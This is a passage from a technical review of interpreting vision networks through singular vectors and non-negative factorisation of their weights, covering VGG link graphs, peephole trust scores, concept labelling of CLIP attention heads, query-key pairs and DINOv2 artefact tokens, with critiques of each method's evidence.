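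Meller and Berkouk also needed to know how much a link's strength, the squared dot product, varies by chance. For large $n$, $n$ times the strength of a random link follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. With 40 neurons, the average strength by chance is 0.025. They set the cut-off for displaying links at the level 15% of random links would exceed, which is about 0.052 in this case. This is lenient, since about 240 of the 1,600 possible links between two layers with 40 components each would pass by chance.

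A convolutional layer needs one more step, because an output direction has one entry per channel while the next layer's input direction has a small patch of weights for each channel. Multiplying each patch by the matching entry of the output direction and adding the results gives a single $k$ by $k$ filter. The link strength is the sum of this filter's squared weights. With $c$ channels between the layers, link strengths average $1/c$ by chance, and their distribution is approximately a chi-squared with $k^2$ degrees of freedom, divided by $ck^2$.

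In the small fully connected digit classifier from the first section, the links between components looked random before training. After training, components with large singular values were strongly linked to one another, while the links of lower-ranked components stayed roughly random. In the deletion test, removing the lower-ranked components left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the strongly linked components account for most of the classifier's accuracy.

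To measure the size of this block, Meller and Berkouk add up the link strengths between the top $i$ components of one layer and the top $j$ of the other. They subtract the total expected by chance and choose the $i$ and $j$ that give the largest excess:

$$\sum_{m \le i}\ \sum_{n \le j} a_{mn} - \frac{ij}{n_0}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of neurons between the layers. They trained classifiers of different widths on Fashion-MNIST, the collection of small clothing pictures. Accuracy rose from 81% with five neurons per hidden layer to 87%, with no significant gain beyond 40 neurons. The size of the block grew far more slowly than the width, so the classifiers used about the same number of dimensions however many they had available.

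These are good results about subspaces. Meller and Berkouk prove that the sum of link strengths measures the overlap between the subspace spanned by the top output directions and the one spanned by the top input directions. Rotating the directions within either subspace wouldn't change the sum. The block could therefore be real and important even if none of its individual directions matched anything a person could name.

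### A chain of contour maps

Meller and Berkouk applied the same analysis to the larger networks VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, using the standard PyTorch versions trained on ImageNet. In each one, they found components with high singular values linked across several consecutive layers, forming a line through the graph that they call a "super-feature".

To find out what the top components respond to, the researchers ran photographs through VGG-16 and displayed these components' response maps in layers 5 to 10. The maps traced the contours of the main object, and the second-ranked components' maps did so less clearly. The researchers left out deeper layers, where the maps are too small to interpret.

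They checked this impression with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that has no connection to neural networks. It convolves a greyscale picture $X$ with two small filters, one for changes from left to right and one for changes from top to bottom:

$$K_x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad K_y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

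The edge strength at each position is $\sqrt{(K_x \star X)^2 + (K_y \star X)^2}$, where $\star$ means sliding the filter over the picture $X$. At a vertical boundary between black (0) and white (1), $K_x$ gives 4 and $K_y$ gives 0. Where the brightness is uniform, both give 0.

Meller and Berkouk took 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and shrank them to the size of the layer's response maps before applying the filter. For each of the top 100 components, they calculated the cosine similarity between the edge map and the absolute value of the component's response map. In layer 6 and the other layers of the chain that they tested, the top component's map was significantly more similar to the edge map than any other component's.

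This is the most systematic evidence that a particular singular vector in a convolutional classifier corresponds to a named visual pattern. It covers many photographs, uses an outside definition of "edge", and compares the top component with 99 others. One weakness is that the Sobel filter marks every edge in the picture, so the numbers support the label "edges" but not "contours of the main object". The evidence for that narrower label is the displayed examples.

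The other is that cosine similarity between two maps without negative values can be high even when they have little in common. If the edge map is 1 on half of the positions and 0 elsewhere, a uniform response map has a similarity of 0.71 with it. Only the differences in similarity between components are therefore informative, and a component could score highest just because it responds wherever the layer is most active. Comparing the edge map with the total activation of all channels, without SVD, would show how much the singular vector adds.

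### Contours or fur?

Brown, by contrast, reported that the top direction was "systematically less interpretable" than the others, and that in the ImageNet VGG-16 it tended to encode something like a fur or hair texture common to many classes. He pointed to four layers, which are the 7th, 10th, 11th and 13th convolutional layers in PyTorch's numbering. At least two of them are therefore in the range where Meller and Berkouk found contours.

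Both descriptions can hold because a response map shows where the signal is strong in a given photograph, while the optimised pictures and exemplars in the work that Brown summarised show what makes the total signal over a whole picture large. For a direction that responds to boundaries, the largest total comes from a picture with boundaries everywhere, and fur is close to that. The four-pixel edge filter behaved similarly, since the strongest input for the whole layer was a set of stripes.

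The Sobel comparison can't rule this out. Halfway through VGG-16, the response maps are 56 or 28 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the original photograph. Shrinking a photograph that much averages away individual hairs, so the edge map contains outlines but very little fur. A component that responded to both outlines and fur would still look like a contour detector.

Another possible explanation is that the two descriptions concern opposite ends of the direction. Meller and Berkouk used absolute values, so their contours could be positive or negative signals, while the published pictures concentrate on positive ones. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing photographs of plain objects with sharp outlines, such as a white mug on a dark table, would help, because a boundary detector should respond to the mug's rim and a fur detector should not.

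On either account, the top direction responds to something that occurs in pictures of almost every class. This fits the digit classifier, where the direction with the largest singular value was significant for all ten digits. The direction's exemplars don't share an object, but "edges" may describe it accurately, which explains how one person can find it hard to interpret while others give it a clear name. In these networks, a large singular value seems to be a poor guide to which directions distinguish one class from another.

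### Peepholes

A third group, at the University of Bologna, uses singular vectors to judge whether a classifier's prediction deserves trust. *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers* (Manovi, Capelli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with a VGG-family network, and *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing* (Manovi, 2026) develops it further. The group doesn't try to name the vectors, but its method works well with very few of them, which could look like evidence that each one is meaningful.

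The method begins by adding the biases to the layer's matrix as an extra column and computing the SVD. It keeps the top input directions and records how much of each one a picture's activations contain. This short list of numbers is the picture's "corevector". A clustering algorithm then sorts the corevectors of the training pictures into groups, with as many groups as there are classes. For a new picture, the method measures the distance $d_c$ from its corevector to the centre of each cluster $c$ and converts the distances into scores that add up to 1:

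$$\text{score}_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Distances of 1, 2 and 4, for example, give scores of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the nearest cluster belongs to the class the network predicted, the layer's activations support the prediction, and the cluster's score indicates how strongly.

Manovi tested this on the second-to-last fully connected layer of VGG8b, a smaller relative of VGG-16, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the layer's weights with an approximation built from nine of its 1,024 directions reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% on both datasets. The clusters matched the network's predictions on most pictures, and mismatches were concentrated in classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs or shirts and tops.

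The number nine probably reflects the number of classes more than visual patterns. Both datasets have ten classes, and a layer this close to the output has already separated them. Nine dimensions are enough to hold the ten class centres, just as a plane can hold any three points. Manovi also used the class labels to choose the number of directions, keeping the fewest for which the clusters matched the classes well.

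Manovi also blended two pictures from different classes in varying proportions. As a sandal turned into a coat, the network's answer switched abruptly at a blend of around 40% to 50%, while the cluster scores changed smoothly and began to fall earlier. Manovi interprets this as better awareness of ambiguity, but the smoothness depends partly on the scale of the distances. Distances of 1 and 2 give scores of 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying both by ten gives 0.99995 and 0.00005, which would make the transition nearly as abrupt as the network's.

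Later versions apply the method to several layers at once and no longer require one cluster per class. Each cluster receives a list of how often its training pictures belong to each class. The final "peephole" for a new picture is the list for the cluster it falls into. Placing the lists from successive layers side by side shows how support for each class develops through the network. For a sunflower in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, support grew steadily for "sunflower", with weaker support for "bee". Manovi suggests "bee" received support because bees often appear in photographs of flowers. The map can't show whether the cluster responds to petals, the colour yellow or something else that sunflowers and bees have in common. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026), a later paper from the same group, applies peepholes to satellite telemetry, which has no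 visual patterns to recognise.

Useful clusters don't show that single vectors are recognisable, because the clusters depend on all the kept directions together. The best agreement came from Gaussian mixture models, which measure the distance from a corevector $z$ to a cluster centre $\mu$ as

$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the shape of the cluster. Suppose that we replace the nine singular vectors with nine others that span the same subspace, using a rotation $R$. The corevector becomes $Rz$, the centre $R\mu$ and the covariance matrix $R\Sigma R^T$. The rotations cancel in the formula, so every distance, score and judgement stays the same. A peephole built from nine meaningless mixtures of the singular vectors would therefore work exactly as well as the original.

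## Singular vectors of attention heads in vision transformers

The tokens of a vision transformer are its patch vectors and the classification token. Each attention or fully connected block computes an update for every token and adds it to the token's current vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In CLIP, the final vector of the classification token is therefore its starting vector plus one contribution from every block. A last linear map then turns that sum into the image's position in the space shared by images and captions.

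Singular vectors are easier to interpret in CLIP's attention heads than in VGG-16 because the heads all write to the same residual stream, which ends in an embedding space shared with text. This makes it possible to use words to interpret a head's output directions. In VGG-16, each convolutional layer has its own set of output channels, so a person needs images to interpret an output direction.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

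Each head has two matrices. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head looks. For a token $x_i$ that receives information and a token $x_j$ that might supply it, the head computes the attention score

$$a_{ij} = x_i^T\,W_{QK}\,x_j$$

Softmax turns the scores for $x_i$ into one row of the attention matrix $A$. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ then determines what the head copies.

Both matrices are products of two thinner ones. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the network that Gentile and colleagues studied most closely, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers, and each of a layer's 16 heads reduces it to 64 numbers before expanding it back to 1,024. $W_{VO}$ is therefore a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with at most 64 nonzero singular values. The last four layers have 4,096 singular components in total.

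The 64 numbers in the middle have no fixed meaning. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, show this for the query and key matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$, whose product $W_q^TW_k$ is the query-key matrix. Replace $W_q$ by $B^TW_q$ and $W_k$ by $B^{-1}W_k$, where $B$ is any invertible matrix. The product becomes

$$(B^TW_q)^T\,B^{-1}W_k = W_q^T\,B\,B^{-1}\,W_k = W_q^TW_k$$

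Changing the basis of a head's queries, with a compensating change to its keys, alters what each of the 64 coordinates measures but leaves every attention score the same. The singular vectors of the product of the query and key weight matrices don't change either, and Pan and colleagues take this as a reason to treat them as feature directions. This is a good reason not to interpret the coordinates inside a head one by one, but a weaker reason to prefer singular vectors, since the eigenvectors of the product are also unchanged.

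### Reading output directions as words

The idea of reading singular vectors as words comes from work on language models. In 2022, Millidge and Black compared the singular vectors of a language model's weights with the vectors it uses for words, and found that the words closest to a singular vector often shared a theme. *Beyond Components* (2025), also on language models, looks for distinct computations that single directions within an attention head carry out.

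Gentile and colleagues adapted the approach to CLIP and call their method SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). They argue that a list of nearest words often misses part of a vector's meaning. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the vocabulary contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest word matches only one of the two concepts. SITH therefore describes each direction as a sum of several concepts.

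The first step passes a singular vector through the end of the network as if it were the classification token's final vector. The result is a vector in the shared space, but pictures and texts occupy separate regions there, so a picture of a dog isn't especially close to the word "dog". Gentile and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average picture vector from the singular vector and the average text vector from each concept. The average picture vector comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned pictures, so their description of SITH as needing no data is not quite accurate.

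An algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit) then chooses the concepts one at a time. It keeps track of the residual $r$, the part of the singular vector that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. If $S$ is the set of concepts chosen so far, each remaining concept $\gamma$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(\gamma) = r \cdot \gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma' \in S} \gamma \cdot \gamma'$$

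The first term is higher for concepts that explain more of the residual, the part of the singular vector not yet accounted for. The second is higher for concepts that resemble those already chosen, and it is zero in the first round. COMP adds the highest-scoring concept, refits all the coefficients to the singular vector, keeping them nonnegative, and updates the residual. In most experiments, it stops after five concepts and uses $\lambda = 0.3$.

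Suppose COMP has already chosen "red" and $\lambda = 0.3$. "Hiking" has a dot product of 0.30 with the residual and 0 with "red", so it scores 0.30. "Scarlet" has a dot product of 0.20 with the residual and 0.60 with "red", so it scores 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.38, and COMP picks it. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP would pick "hiking", which explains more of the vector but makes the list harder to understand.

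COMP describes only one end of each direction because its coefficients can't be negative. Which end it describes depends on the arbitrary sign that the SVD software returns. Gentile and colleagues mention this arbitrary sign when they compare networks before and after fine-tuning, but not when they label vectors. The other end also matters, because the head writes the opposite of the labelled output direction when a token has a negative dot product with the component's input direction.

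### Colours, seasons and watermarks

The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million entries. The table shows some of the concepts that COMP selected for output directions in ViT-L/14. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Layer, head | Component | Some of the chosen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 23, 8 | 1st | pink red, red telephone, scarlet reds |
| 22, 7 | 1st | late december, winterwear, barren trees in winter |
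| 20, 4 | 1st | two girls, two combatants, comedy duos, two credit cards |
| 21, 11 | 4th | ocean beach, surf culture, catalina island |
| 22, 3 | 5th | controlling wrist, short jacket, small mug |
| 23, 0 | 4th | comforting drink, paramount titles, stainless iron |

The first four are easy to name. "Two of something" is a good example, because the concepts have nothing else in common. Gentile and colleagues summarise the last two as "miscellaneous objects" and "steel + drink", neither of which is really a single pattern.

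The leading components of a head often belong to one theme. In the last layer, head 8 handles colours, head 0 handles materials and head 11 handles letters. Head 11's concepts include "mcos" and "msfc" for the letter M. The photographs that best match its directions contain watermarks with those letters, so CLIP is recognising written text. Gentile and colleagues found similar heads for colours and locations in CLIP networks of other sizes, and a head for numbers in MobileCLIP, a variant with a different architecture.

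Most of these patterns are more abstract than edges or textures. Gentile and colleagues analysed only the late layers in detail, and the concepts fitted less well in layers 20 to 22 than in layer 23. They suggest that earlier layers contain simpler visual features, for which ConceptNet has few entries. The network's final linear map may also contribute, because it suits only the final state of the residual stream and so distorts directions from earlier layers. The method therefore works worst on the kind of pattern that researchers found in the early layers of convolutional networks.

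The labels for a component's input and output directions are harder to interpret together. In head 8, the input directions of the first five components are labelled "yellowish", "orange", "yellow", "light green" and "brown", and the corresponding output directions are labelled "red", "purple", "blue", "orange" and "yellow-blue". Gentile and colleagues count this as strong agreement because both sides are colours, but if the head simply copied colours to the classification token, each component would have the same colour on both sides. In a head for people, the first component's input direction is labelled "women" and its output direction "men". Flipping the sign doesn't help, since it reverses both directions. The labels may identify a head's theme correctly but still describe a component's function poorly.

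### How well the concepts fit

Gentile and colleagues evaluated each set of concepts for fidelity and coherence. They measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between the singular vector and the vector rebuilt from its concepts. For coherence, they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the concepts point to one theme. Taking the nearest concepts gave coherent lists with low fidelity, and adding more concepts hardly raised it. COMP without its similarity term ($\lambda = 0$) had high fidelity but mixed unrelated concepts. The full COMP algorithm gave the best compromise between fidelity and coherence, for both input and output directions.

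High coherence isn't strong evidence that the vector has one meaning, because COMP rewards similar concepts by design and the nearest neighbours of almost any vector tend to resemble one another. High fidelity is weak evidence too, because a very large vocabulary contains something close to any direction. Among 1.35 million random directions in a 768-dimensional space, like the shared space of ViT-L/14, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with it, and five chosen greedily can together reach nearly 0.4. Real concepts cluster by topic, so the true chance level could be quite different. Running COMP on random directions from the same heads would measure it, but Gentile and colleagues report no such control for the labels.

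No method rebuilt every singular vector perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is partly noise or information with no meaning that people could name. It could also include visual patterns that people would recognise at once but seldom write about, such as a particular arrangement of light and dark, and a text-based analysis couldn't distinguish these from noise.

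The missing part seems to matter little for CLIP's usual task, zero-shot classification, in which CLIP classifies pictures without further training by comparing each picture's vector with the vectors of the class names. Replacing the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions barely reduced accuracy on several datasets. However, class names are words too, so this test would not detect the loss of visual content that words don't capture.

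To connect the labels with pictures, Gentile and colleagues searched CC12M for the pictures whose classification token at the relevant layer was most similar to each singular vector. They gave a collage of four of these pictures, along with the vector's concepts, to a language model that can process images, which rated the match as 0, 1 or 2. The average scores were high in all four layers and highest in the last. They were also higher than those of TextSpan, an earlier method by Gandelsman and colleagues that labels whole heads from their activations on a large set of photographs.

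High scores were fairly easy to get because the judge had instructions to "be imaginative" and accept symbolic connections, and two matching pictures out of four were enough for full marks. A harder test would pair each collage with the concepts of a different vector from the same head. If "red" pictures scored nearly as well with the label "purple", the test would confirm only the head's theme. The collages also contain only the most extreme pictures, which were a poor guide to ordinary responses in the studies of neurons by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel.

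### Removing backgrounds from bird photographs

Intervention is a stricter test of the labels. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds on backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats. A network that relies on the background will mistake a duck in a forest for a land bird. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

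Gentile and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the concepts for all 4,096 components in the last four layers and asked it to rate how strongly each component's concepts referred to an outdoor location. They set the singular value to zero for every component rated 3 or higher out of 5. As a control, they removed the same number of components at random and averaged the results over five runs.

| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
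|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| random components removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| whole heads removed, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| components labelled as locations removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This result is the best evidence that the labels describe something the network uses. Nobody tuned the edit on bird photographs. Deleting the parts of the weights whose labels indicated background had the expected effect, while deleting random parts did slight harm.

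How much the individual singular vectors contribute is less clear. Removing whole heads gained 20.1 points in the worst group, compared with 22.7 for removing singular vectors, so most of the benefit comes from finding the right heads. The random control spread its deletions over all the heads, so it can't separate the effect of choosing the right heads from that of choosing the right vectors. A test of the vectors could remove the same number of random directions from the same heads, within each head's 64-dimensional output space. The remaining 2.6 points are consistent with a real advantage for singular vectors, although part of the difference could come from the two methods selecting different heads.

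### Smaller effects on other tasks

In a second edit, Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP return harmless results for searches involving violence, nudity and similar content. GPT-5-mini again rated the components. The researchers set the singular value to 0 for components rated strongly unsafe and to −1 for borderline ones. This is odd because a borderline component with a singular value of 0.5 ends up reversed and twice as strong, a more drastic change than deletion.

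The test measured how often the correct safe picture or caption appeared among the first ten results. Safe-CLIP is a network that other researchers trained specifically for this purpose.

| Search | CLIP (%) | Edited CLIP (%) | Safe-CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe caption | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| safe picture | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| unsafe caption | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| unsafe picture | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

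Gentile and colleagues describe this as an improvement, particularly for unsafe searches, but the gains there are 0.2 and 1.5 points, and Safe-CLIP is far ahead. Their edited network beats Safe-CLIP on safe searches, but so does unedited CLIP. The comparison isn't exact, because Safe-CLIP started from a different version of CLIP. The labels didn't predict the size of the edit's effect, but they may still be correct, because unsafe content may also pass through the fully connected blocks or earlier layers, which the edit didn't change.

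In the third experiment, Gentile and colleagues turned singular values up or down according to how relevant each component was to a classification task. They broke each class name down into simpler concepts, pooled these over all the classes, and compared them with the concepts of each singular vector. If component $i$ has concepts $\gamma_k$ with coefficients $w_k$, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k \max_{\gamma' \in \Gamma_{\text{task}}} \gamma_k \cdot \gamma'$$

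where $\Gamma_{\text{task}}$ is the pool of task concepts. They multiplied the singular value by $R_i + \tau$, or by 0.8 if that was larger. The constant $\tau$ sets how relevant a component must be before its singular value grows.

Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random factors lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The effect is in the expected direction in all three cases, but such small gains provide little evidence about any particular label.

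### What fine-tuning changes

Gentile and colleagues also trained CLIP further on images of flowers, pets and birds, adjusting only the value and output matrices of the last four layers. They then paired each old output direction with the closest new one, ignoring signs, and gave more weight to pairs with large singular values. The directions barely changed under either ordinary training or LoRA, which trains only a small number of extra weights.

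The directions with large singular values mostly stayed the same despite the extra training, which eases the concern about near-ties between singular values. The measure is less informative about directions with smaller singular values, because they contribute little to it.

The SVD can also decompose the change in weights, $\Delta W = W_{VO}^{\text{after}} - W_{VO}^{\text{before}}$. COMP assigned the leading directions of $\Delta W$ concepts such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" when the model was trained on flowers, and "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" when it was trained on pets. GPT-5-mini rated most of the directions as related to the new task.

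The examples are convincing, but the judge's standard was very low. One related concept out of five was enough, and for flowers anything to do with nature counted. If a fifth of all concepts counted, $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of sets of five independent concepts would pass. COMP's concepts aren't independent, so the real chance level would be different. Asking the judge the same question about the singular vectors before fine-tuning would have given a baseline.

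### Pairs of patterns in the query-key matrix

The query-key matrix doesn't write anything into the residual stream. It takes two tokens and returns a score, so both of its singular vectors describe something the head looks for. Pan and colleagues decompose it as

$$a_{ij} = \sigma_1 (u_1 \cdot x_i)(v_1 \cdot x_j) + \sigma_2 (u_2 \cdot x_i)(v_2 \cdot x_j) + \dots$$

The query direction $u_n$ describes the token that attends, and the key direction $v_n$ describes the token it attends to. Suppose each token has two numbers, one for "fish" and one for "person", and a head has a single component with $u = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\sigma = 3$. A fish token (1, 0) gives a person token (0, 1) a score of 3, but the person token gives the fish token a score of 0, so information flows only from the person to the fish.

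The score is also positive when both dot products are negative, so the component above would connect a token of (−1, 0) with one of (0, −1), regardless of what those tokens represent. For this reason, Pan and colleagues treat both the positive and negative directions of each singular vector as features.

To find out what a component connects, researchers found the ImageNet pictures in which it produced the highest scores, and coloured each picture to show where the query and key directions responded. In early layers of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the directions usually represented colour or texture, and sometimes position in the picture. Directions in later layers represented parts of objects or whole objects. In one component, the query direction responded to animal faces and the key direction to eyes, noses and mouths. In others, the query direction responded to the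 lower part of a car and the key direction to its upper part and wheels, or the query to a fish in someone's hand and the key to the person, or the query to the background and the key to food.

These pairs are easy to understand, and they suggest what attention is for. A fish token that takes in information about a nearby person could come to represent a fish that someone is holding. But the labels come from people looking at the eight strongest pictures for selected components. Objects that interact also appear together in photographs, so even two unrelated directions could highlight a fish and a person in the same picture. Highlighting random pairs of directions in the same way would show how often a pair looks meaningful by chance.

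Pan and colleagues have better evidence for a broader claim, that early layers connect similar tokens and later layers connect different ones. They studied 16 vision transformers, first with 2,001 pictures that each contain a group of similar objects and one that stands out. In most networks, tokens in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and in later layers they attended increasingly to other objects or the background. The weights followed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity of each query direction with its key direction, using the singular values as weights:

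$$\text{average similarity} = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n\,(u_n \cdot v_n)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}$$

The average was high in early layers and usually fell with depth, in some networks to zero. In several networks, including the DINO networks, it rose again in the final layers. Pan and colleagues suspect that the training goal causes this rise, because networks trained to fill in hidden patches need neighbouring tokens to agree. Fine-tuning one of these networks on ImageNet labels removed the rise.

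This result holds whether or not the individual singular vectors mean anything. The numerator of the average is the trace of the query-key matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which doesn't require an SVD to compute, and the denominator is the sum of the singular values. The average therefore describes the whole head and isn't evidence for the names given to single components.

Pan and colleagues tested the components more directly with ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined and labelled every object. For each component, they took the five pictures with the strongest scores and checked whether the query and key directions responded most strongly to the same object. This was more likely in early layers than in late ones, although the networks differed considerably.

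*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same decomposition and separates interactions based on a token's position from those based on its content. In a network trained with labels, a few top components account for a large share of both kinds of interaction, so they are a sensible place to start looking, at least in that network.

### A leading direction that shows nothing

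DINOv2, a successor to DINO, has an important leading direction that corresponds to no visual pattern. Some of its patch tokens are artefacts, with vectors far longer than the others. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured these artefacts on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the largest version of DINOv2. In the last layer, the average length was 434.0 for artefacts and 57.6 for normal tokens. Artefacts in the same picture pointed in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them, compared with 72.8 for all pairs of patch tokens. The average artefacts of different pictures differed by only 5.5 degrees.

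A direction that hardly depends on the image probably comes from the weights. Wang and colleagues compare the process to power iteration, with the layers as the repeated multiplications. Suppose every layer doubles a token's component along one direction and multiplies the rest by 1.1. After ten layers, the component along that direction has grown by a factor of 1,024 and the rest by 2.6, so a token that began with 1% of its length along that direction now points mostly along it.

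To test this, they replaced each layer of DINOv2 with a linear approximation. They imagined a picture with a single token, which has nothing to attend to but itself, so the attention table is just the number 1 and only the value and output matrices remain. For the fully connected block, they fitted a linear map to the block's responses to 100,000 random inputs. Adding the token's existing vector, which the residual stream carries forward, gives one matrix $E_i$ for each layer. The product

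$$G_i = E_i\,E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

approximates everything the network does up to layer $i$.

The leading output direction of $G_i$ was very close to the measured artefact direction after layer 20. Each layer's attention block alone gave angles below 40 degrees after layer 19. This is still a close match, because two random directions in a space with more than a thousand dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. When Wang and colleagues measured the angles between the patch tokens of one picture and a random direction, the artefacts no longer stood out.

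The linear account predicts the direction of the artefacts but not which patches become artefacts. In an exactly linear network, every token with some component along the strong direction would drift towards it. Most tokens in DINOv2 don't, so the nonlinear steps or the attention between patches must prevent the drift.

Wang and colleagues then repaired the network by training only its singular values, keeping the singular vectors fixed. This training, on 30,000 pictures, made artefact tokens more like their neighbours. Most singular values that changed became smaller, and the largest ones changed most. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet stayed almost the same, at 83.51% compared with 83.53%. The network improved at tasks that need accurate information about every patch. On ADE20K, the average overlap between predicted and true object regions rose from 48.8% to 51.1%.

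This singular direction explains a specific behaviour, and changing the gains has the predicted effect, so it would count as a success if judged by intervention alone. But the direction is nearly identical in every photograph, and Wang and colleagues conclude that artefact tokens carry almost no information about the picture. Earlier research had suggested that such tokens tend to replace redundant patches. If so, a person who searched for exemplar patches might find many patches of empty sky and mistakenly name the direction "sky".

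## Other ways of factorising the weights

The directions in an SVD must be perpendicular, their entries can have either sign, and there can't be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. These rules come from linear algebra, and training doesn't particularly push a network to organise what it learns in a way that fits them. Other factorisations have different rules and can split the same weights into quite different parts.

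### Factors that can only add

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table $M$ without negative entries by a product $AB$ of two thinner tables that have none either. The researcher chooses the number of factors, which is the number of columns in $A$ and rows in $B$. Software usually starts from a rough guess and reduces the squared error

$$\lVert M - AB \rVert^2$$

by adjusting $A$ while holding $B$ fixed, then $B$ while holding $A$ fixed, until the error stops falling. Since no entry is negative, one factor can't cancel part of another.

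Weights can be negative, so *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) used a one-sided version of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) on InceptionV1. A factor's channel weights must be non-negative, but its spatial weights, which determine where it excites or inhibits a neuron, can have either sign. One way to do this with ordinary NMF is to put the positive weights and the absolute values of the negative weights in separate rows.

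Suppose that a neuron looks at two positions and four channels. Channels H1 and H2 respond to fine texture, and L1 and L2 respond to smooth areas. The neuron has these weights:

| Position | H1 | H2 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| right | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Separating the signs gives four rows:

| Row | H1 | H2 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, positive | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
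| left, negative | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| right, positive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| right, negative | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two factors, (2, 1, 0, 0) for fine texture and (0, 0, 2, 1) for smoothness, reproduce this table exactly. Fine texture excites the neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right, and smoothness does the opposite.

An SVD of the original two rows needs only one component, with the channel direction (2, 1, −2, −1)/√10. This is more compact, but it merges the two textures into one direction, "fine minus smooth". A signal of zero along this direction could mean that all four channels are inactive or that both textures are equally strong. An NMF factor has no negative weights, and channel outputs can't be negative after ReLU, so the factor's signal is zero only when all its channels are inactive.

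The drawback of NMF is that it usually needs more components than the SVD to fit the weights equally well, because the SVD gives the smallest possible squared error for a given number of components.

### High and low frequencies

Schubert and colleagues found 15 neurons about a third of the way through InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. A typical example is the mesh of a microphone in front of a blurred background. Most of the strongest weights into each neuron came from the same two clusters of earlier neurons, but the spatial arrangement of these weights differed between neurons.

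To check these clusters, the researchers factorised the weights into two factors. InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels with a layer of one-pixel filters just before this point, so they multiplied together the weights on either side of it, ignoring the ReLU in between. They then optimised an image for each factor. One image showed generic fine, high-frequency texture, and the other showed generic coarse, low-frequency texture.

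They also tested the names on artificial textures made from cosine waves of different wavelengths and angles. One factor responded to short waves and the other to long waves, and the angle had little effect on either. This is better evidence than a set of exemplars, because the names predict how the response should change when only the wavelength changes. The high-frequency name is incomplete, however, because that factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta.

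In the real network, the spatial weights of the two factors were almost exact opposites, as in the four-channel example. An SVD of the same weights would therefore put most of both factors into one component, with fine texture at one end and smoothness at the other. Visualising only the positive end would miss one of the two patterns.

The narrow layer could partly explain why the result is so clean, since weights that pass through only a few channels already resemble a factorisation. It can't be the whole explanation, because Schubert and colleagues found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including where no such layer exists. Selection is a more serious limitation. The researchers had already identified the 15 neurons, out of 256 in the layer, and noticed the two clusters before they ran NMF, so their result doesn't show how many factors of an entire layer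 would be recognisable.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) recommends NMF as a quick way to look at any neuron's weights. With three factors, each can be assigned red, green or blue, so that the colour at each position of a filter shows how much of each factor is there. *Weight Banding* (2021) used NMF displays to reveal an unusually uniform spatial pattern in the last layer of ImageNet convolutional networks. These displays show how weights vary across a filter, not what its channels mean.

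*Visualizing Weights* also describes cases where factors are hard to interpret. Neurons that detect object boundaries respond to a change between fine and smooth texture in either direction, so one factor of their weights combines detectors for both directions. Factorising each neuron separately gives each one its own factors, which makes it hard to understand the layer as a whole. Like singular vectors, factors also combine several channels, while ReLU acts on each channel separately.

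Unlike the SVD, NMF can have several exact solutions that differ by more than signs:

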